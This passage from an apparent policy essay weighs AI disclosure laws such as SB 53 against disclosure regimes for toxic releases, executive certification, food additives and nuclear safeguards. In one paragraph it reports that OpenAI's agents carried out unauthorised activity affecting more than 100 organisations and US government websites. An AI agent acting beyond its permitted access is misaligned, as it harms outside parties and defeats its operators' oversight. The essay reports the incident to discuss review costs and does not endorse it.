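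However, this money goes to investors. A hospital harmed by a model could not claim it, and a false safety statement that never affected the share price might cost the company nothing. The rules also encourage companies to list every risk they can think of, because disclosing a risk helps them defeat a later claim that they hid it. Anthropic's warning is more specific than most, but it does not commit the company to slow down.

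It is also unclear whether the filing has changed anything. thezvi found the filing's sentence alarming and noted that the reaction was relatively quiet, which he thought the election might partly explain. Anthropic was already publishing figures on how much of its research Claude does, so it might have issued a similar warning even if it hadn't been selling shares.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements could apply to the same document if the passage concerned catastrophic risk. The attorney general could then sue too, though a $1 million penalty would hardly matter to a company that was also being sued by its shareholders.

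### What declaring has cost

No developer appears to have published how much staff time SB 53 takes. The best official figure is still the US Commerce Department's estimate for its abandoned quarterly reports, roughly 333 hours a year per company. SB 53 requires different documents, so complying could take several times as long. That would still be a tiny burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, especially one that already wrote system cards.

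Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, considers the requirements very light, since companies choose their own safety plans and may change them. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has not publicly treated SB 53 as an intolerable burden. In February it said it was confident that it was complying with the act, and after the attack its leaders called for strengthening it.

Other companies object more to what they must reveal than to the time it takes. xAI challenged the training-data law in court, arguing that the disclosures would show competitors how it develops its models. If the information is valuable, revealing it harms a company more than the paperwork does. But a company can easily exaggerate this harm, because outsiders can't see the secret it says it is protecting.

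Filing in several states adds some duplication. From 2027, a large developer will have to file internal-use summaries with California, New York and Illinois, which makes twelve a year if it files all of them quarterly. If each quarter's summary takes 50 hours to write and five hours to adapt for each additional state, the total is 240 hours a year, of which only 40 come from the duplication. At $200 an hour, those 40 hours cost $8,000.

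The duplication would grow if other states passed similar laws, and CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Different definitions would cost companies more than filing extra copies, because lawyers would have to decide state by state whether an event counts. For now, the laws are similar enough that a company can prepare one set of facts and work to the shortest deadline.

Finding out what a company's models have done can cost far more than filing a report about it. After the attack, OpenAI assigned about 7,000 graphics processors to review its records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had roughly 50 petabytes of data to analyse and expected the work to take months, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). Ninety days at that rate would cost at least $45 million, more than 600 times the estimated yearly cost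 of the Commerce Department's paperwork.

By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It had also disclosed unexpected activity on websites run by the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 53 did not require this review, so the cost of complying with the act does not include it. But before the review, OpenAI could not have accurately told the state what its agents had been doing.

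## What do declaration duties in other industries show?

AI declaration duties are too new to have much of a record, but other industries have had similar duties for decades. American factories publish their toxic releases, executives certify their companies' accounts, food makers may tell the government about new ingredients, and states declare their nuclear material to inspectors. In each case, declaration alone achieved less than its supporters hoped, and the results depended heavily on what accompanied it.

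### Publishing toxic releases

Since 1987, American manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, if they make or use more than a set amount of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The duty doesn't require plants to limit or reduce their releases, so the inventory is a good test of the effect of publicity alone.

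Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA presented the programme as a great success. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, asked whether publicity had caused the fall. Nobody had tracked toxic releases before 1987, so she could not compare plants before and after the duty began. Instead, she linked petroleum refineries' reports to confidential census data on their production and pollution-control spending, and compared refineries in states with stricter and looser rules.

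The refineries had become much cleaner, and they had not done so by switching to unlisted chemicals. But their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which the law does limit. The equipment for meeting those limits apparently removed toxic chemicals too. Toxic emissions were also markedly lower, relative to refinery size, in states with specific targets for reducing them.

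Earlier studies had found that heavy polluters' share prices fell when the EPA published the data, which would give companies a reason to clean up. But Bui noticed that these studies exaggerated the evidence by treating each company's fall as independent. The EPA publishes every company's figures on the same day, so any other news that day affects them all. After she corrected for this, the effect on oil companies was no longer statistically significant. She thinks publicity most probably worked by giving state and local governments information that they used to write stricter rules.

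Some of the reported fall may not have happened. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings. According to Bui, the government's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. Minnesota officials searched for plants that had not reported and found many, but these were mostly small polluters, so the totals barely changed. As late as 2019, the EPA's inspector general warned that the published figures for public sewage works were inaccurate, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

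Errors can also make a place look more polluted than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it was a false alarm. The frightening figures were public on the EPA's website but had led to no public outcry or enforcement, so apparently hardly anyone who could have acted on them or corrected them was reading them.

A later fall is just as hard to attribute to disclosure. According to ENR's *EPA Data Says Industrial Toxin Release is Down*, plants reported releasing 57% less into the air in 2017 than in 2007, and electric utilities accounted for the largest share of the decrease. Utilities closed many coal plants in that decade and faced new federal limits on mercury, so disclosure was at most one of several causes.

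The inventory's figures are easier to compare than most AI declarations. A tonne of benzene is the same at every plant, so a state can rank polluters and set targets. A FLOP count would allow similar comparisons, but a company's own summary of its catastrophic risks doesn't.

### Making executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports personally and to vouch for the internal controls behind them. Section 906 adds criminal penalties, as *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

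Accounts did improve after 2002. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) looked for unusual accruals at American companies from 1987 to 2005. Accruals are accounting estimates for money a company has earned or owes but not yet received or paid. A manager can inflate profits by, for example, underestimating how many customers will fail to pay. Manipulation of accruals grew until 2002 and then fell significantly. But manipulation through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward, rose after the act. Managers seem to have moved from methods that an auditor could challenge to legal ones that were harder to detect.

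The improvement can't be credited to certification alone, because the same act created a regulator for auditors and required audits of internal controls. Australia is a cleaner test. It required executives to certify internal controls from 2008 until 2015, and during that time companies there also relied more on real business decisions than on accruals to manage their profits.

Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that signed certifications did not sway investors. Haslem's explanation, reported by Florida State University (2007), was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

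Prosecutors have rarely charged executives with false certification, and the first case against a chief executive shows why the charge is hard to prove. In 2003 they charged Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth during a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Several of his finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but his lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a civil suit on behalf of shareholders ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The civil suit required less proof and did not depend on his certification.

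Under Section 304, regulators do not have to prove what an executive knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay bonuses and some share profits from the period. Regulators have enforced this against executives whom they did not accuse of taking part in the misconduct. In 2011, for example, the former head of CSK Auto, a car-parts retailer, agreed to return $2.8 million. A similar rule for AI could make executives repay bonuses if their company's published risk report turned out to be materially false, whether or not they had read the test results.

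The comparison is limited because an executive who signs accounts relies on detailed accounting standards and an outside auditor who has checked the figures, while no comparable standards exist for AI risks. SB 1047 would have required a senior executive to sign a yearly compliance statement about those risks. If the assessment were vague, a prosecutor would have very little to prove false.

### Telling the government only if you want to

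Since 1958, US law has required approval for new food additives but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe. Congress had ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the exemption as letting a manufacturer decide for itself, without telling anyone, that even a novel ingredient qualifies. In 1997 the agency, short of staff, proposed the current system, in which manufacturers can choose to notify it of these decisions. According to *Secret Ingredients*, the FDA's most favourable reply is that it has "no questions", and it expressly does not confirm that the substance is safe.

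Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have sold without notifying the FDA. Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* reports that at least 1,000 had reached the market this way by 2011, while companies had filed just over 1,200 notices by March 2025. On those figures, companies did not notify the FDA about close to half of the ingredients, and the true share may be higher because the estimate of 1,000 dates from 2011.

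Tara flour, a protein ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree, illustrates the danger. In 2022, nearly 400 people reported illness to the FDA after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained it. The seller identified the flour as the cause. The FDA had no record of a notice for the flour, and concluded in 2024 that it did not qualify as generally recognized as safe.

The notices that companies do file also have weaknesses. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) examined 403 notices that the FDA handled between 2015 and 2020. In 57% of them, the manufacturer relied on a panel of experts that it or a consulting firm had convened. In another 30%, it relied on its own employee, and in 13% on an employee of a hired firm. Seven people filled 46% of the 732 panel places, and two of them served together 28 times. The FDA published draft advice on avoiding conflicts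 of interest in 2017, but none of the panels in the next three years followed it. One of the three authors works for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that wants stricter rules, but anyone can check the counts against the public notices.

Under the FDA's voluntary notice system for food ingredients, a company that dislikes the agency's questions can ask it to stop its review and still sell the ingredient. Voluntary notice therefore fails in the cases where officials have doubts. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) reports that the agency stopped evaluating 231 of 1,215 resolved notices, or 19%.

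In August 2026 the FDA proposed making the notices compulsory. Companies could still sell an ingredient before filing and during the review. For a year, companies with ingredients already on the market could send a shorter filing without safety data. The penalty is also weak, since a company that ignored the duty would mainly move up the FDA's list for later review. The agency is taking comments until 9 December. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a serious legal challenge, because the FDA stated in 2016 that it had no express authority to require notices.

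Food is a harder case than AI in one respect, because thousands of companies sell ingredients, while officials can easily name the few that train frontier models. But Trump's voluntary review has the same weakness as the old food notices, because developers can choose not to take part.

### Declaring to an inspector

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then count and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to detect anyone moving it. Before 1991, they worked almost entirely at places where the state had declared material.

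Iraq passed these inspections throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access to the country. With help from a defector and satellite images, they discovered a large secret programme for enriching uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre where IAEA inspectors had regularly checked the declared material in some buildings while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in others.

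The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can sign in addition to their existing agreement. It extends the declaration to uranium mines, research on producing nuclear fuel and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit undeclared places to resolve questions, usually with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal enrichment that ended long before.

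North Korea had already shown how useful such sampling could be. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples contradicted this, indicating that it had separated plutonium several times and so probably had more. Without a specific declaration, the samples would have been much harder to interpret. But when the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty, and the inspectors could not force it to open the sites.

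No statistical study can show how many nuclear weapons programmes the Additional Protocol has prevented, because too few countries have tried to build weapons and most of those would have had other reasons to stop. The protocol also depends on states' consent. About 140 states have one in force, but Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. A national government would have more power over an AI company than the IAEA has over a state, because it could get a court order. But the government would have less physical evidence, because training runs leave no radioactive dust and the developer holds most of the records.

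### Safety files in nuclear energy, aviation and healthcare

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) look at a different kind of declaration, the safety documents that companies keep for regulators, courts and insurers. They argue that frontier AI developers should document their work throughout development, and that this would make models safer and reduce careful companies' exposure to lawsuits.

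Kierans and colleagues cite Japan's nuclear industry as a warning. Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, its oversight system had formal compliance procedures but encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of inconvenient facts. They want records to explain why managers accepted a risk, as well as show that the managers followed the procedure. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of this kind can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and help it get insurance.

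In aviation, the DO-178C standard requires developers to document software so that an auditor can trace it throughout its life. Authorities audit this work, and breaking the rules has legal consequences. In healthcare, a patient harmed by a doctor who used AI may be unable to show whether the doctor or the software made the mistake. Kierans and colleagues conclude that describing a finished product isn't enough, because hospitals cannot judge when to use it without knowing how the developer built and tested it.

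| Field | What the documents record | Who can use them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Risks and the reasons for accepting them | Regulators, courts, insurers | Staff may follow procedures while ignoring danger |
| Aviation software | Each stage of the software's life | Aviation authorities | AI may gain abilities that nobody specified |
| Healthcare AI | Performance, including for different groups of patients | Doctors and hospitals | Little information about development |

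Aviation seems the best model, because the auditor sees the work itself and can delay a product, but it can still fail when officials lack the most important fact. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, despite extensive certification records. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled officials about the flight-control software involved.

The claim that documentation reduces liability is also less certain than Kierans and colleagues suggest. They argue from comparisons between industries and do not measure accidents or lawsuits before and after a documentation rule. The good records that insurers may say they value can also help a victim's lawyer.

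### Does mandated disclosure fail?

Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that compulsory disclosure is very common and rarely works. For it to work, legislators must choose the right facts, companies must provide them properly, and readers must notice, understand and use them. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, disclosure would work only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Ben-Shahar and Schneider think legislators choose disclosure anyway because it looks like action, costs the government little and provokes less opposition than real limits.

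Their best examples concern consumers, who face far more small print than anyone could read. A study of software shoppers by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) found that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement. This evidence applies only partly to AI, where overload is a smaller problem because California's Office of Emergency Services employs people to read a few companies' filings. The political argument applies better, since legislators in California and New York passed disclosure laws after stronger rules had failed.

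The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. She called these "symbolic structures", and some did little to reduce discrimination. Edelman and colleagues (2011) analysed a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, without asking whether they worked.

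This is probably the more serious danger for AI. A company writes its own safety framework, sets up a committee and reports that it followed the framework. If courts came to treat this as reasonable care, the company would have helped set the legal standard it had to meet. But formal structures can have real effects. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that giving particular people responsibility for diversity increased the number of women and Black people in management much more than training did.

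Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic about disclosure. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they compared 18 disclosure policies and concluded that such policies work when the information fits into decisions people already make, and when the company notices their response and has a reason to improve. They favour examples like Los Angeles restaurants, which from 1998 had to display a hygiene grade at the entrance, where customers could see it while choosing where to eat.

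Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that after the grades began, hygiene scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the data but found no clear effect on illness, because an earlier salmonella outbreak had made the later fall look like an improvement. The grades may have changed restaurants' scores more than customers' health. Even in this favourable case, inspectors rather than restaurants chose the grades.

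The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both would expect a long document with no particular reader to fail. Fung and his colleagues add that a short, comparable fact can work if it reaches someone about to make a decision, such as a hospital choosing between two models or an official deciding which one to test.

### Conditions for changing behaviour

None of the four regimes is a controlled experiment, but their better results have some conditions in common.

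| Regime | Could outsiders test the declaration? | Who could act on it? | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Only in part | State and local governments | Probably, mostly alongside other pollution rules |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Yes, through audits | Regulators, prosecutors and investors | Yes, but some manipulation took other forms |
| Voluntary food notices | Only if the company filed one | The FDA, usually after sale began | Little sign of it |
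| IAEA declarations with the Additional Protocol | Yes, through inspections and samples | The IAEA's board and the UN Security Council | Probably, though states can refuse |

Independent checking helped in every regime that had it, but its scope mattered as much as its thoroughness. IAEA inspectors correctly verified the material Iraq declared but missed the enrichment programme nearby. When auditors limited one kind of accounting trick, managers turned to another. A good check therefore needs a way to search outside the declaration, such as access to undeclared sites or information from employees.

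Someone also needs the power to act on what the declaration reveals, which seems to matter even more than accuracy. States could use the toxic release data to set targets even though the data were full of errors. The IAEA had good evidence against North Korea but could not gain entry. Officials who had doubts about a food notice also lacked this power, because the company could withdraw the notice and keep selling.

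Finally, the consequence has to depend on the substance of the declaration and be likely enough to matter. A 20-year prison sentence that prosecutors almost never obtain may worry an executive less than a rule that takes back last year's bonus. The most effective pressure on a refinery came from pollution limits that applied whatever it declared.
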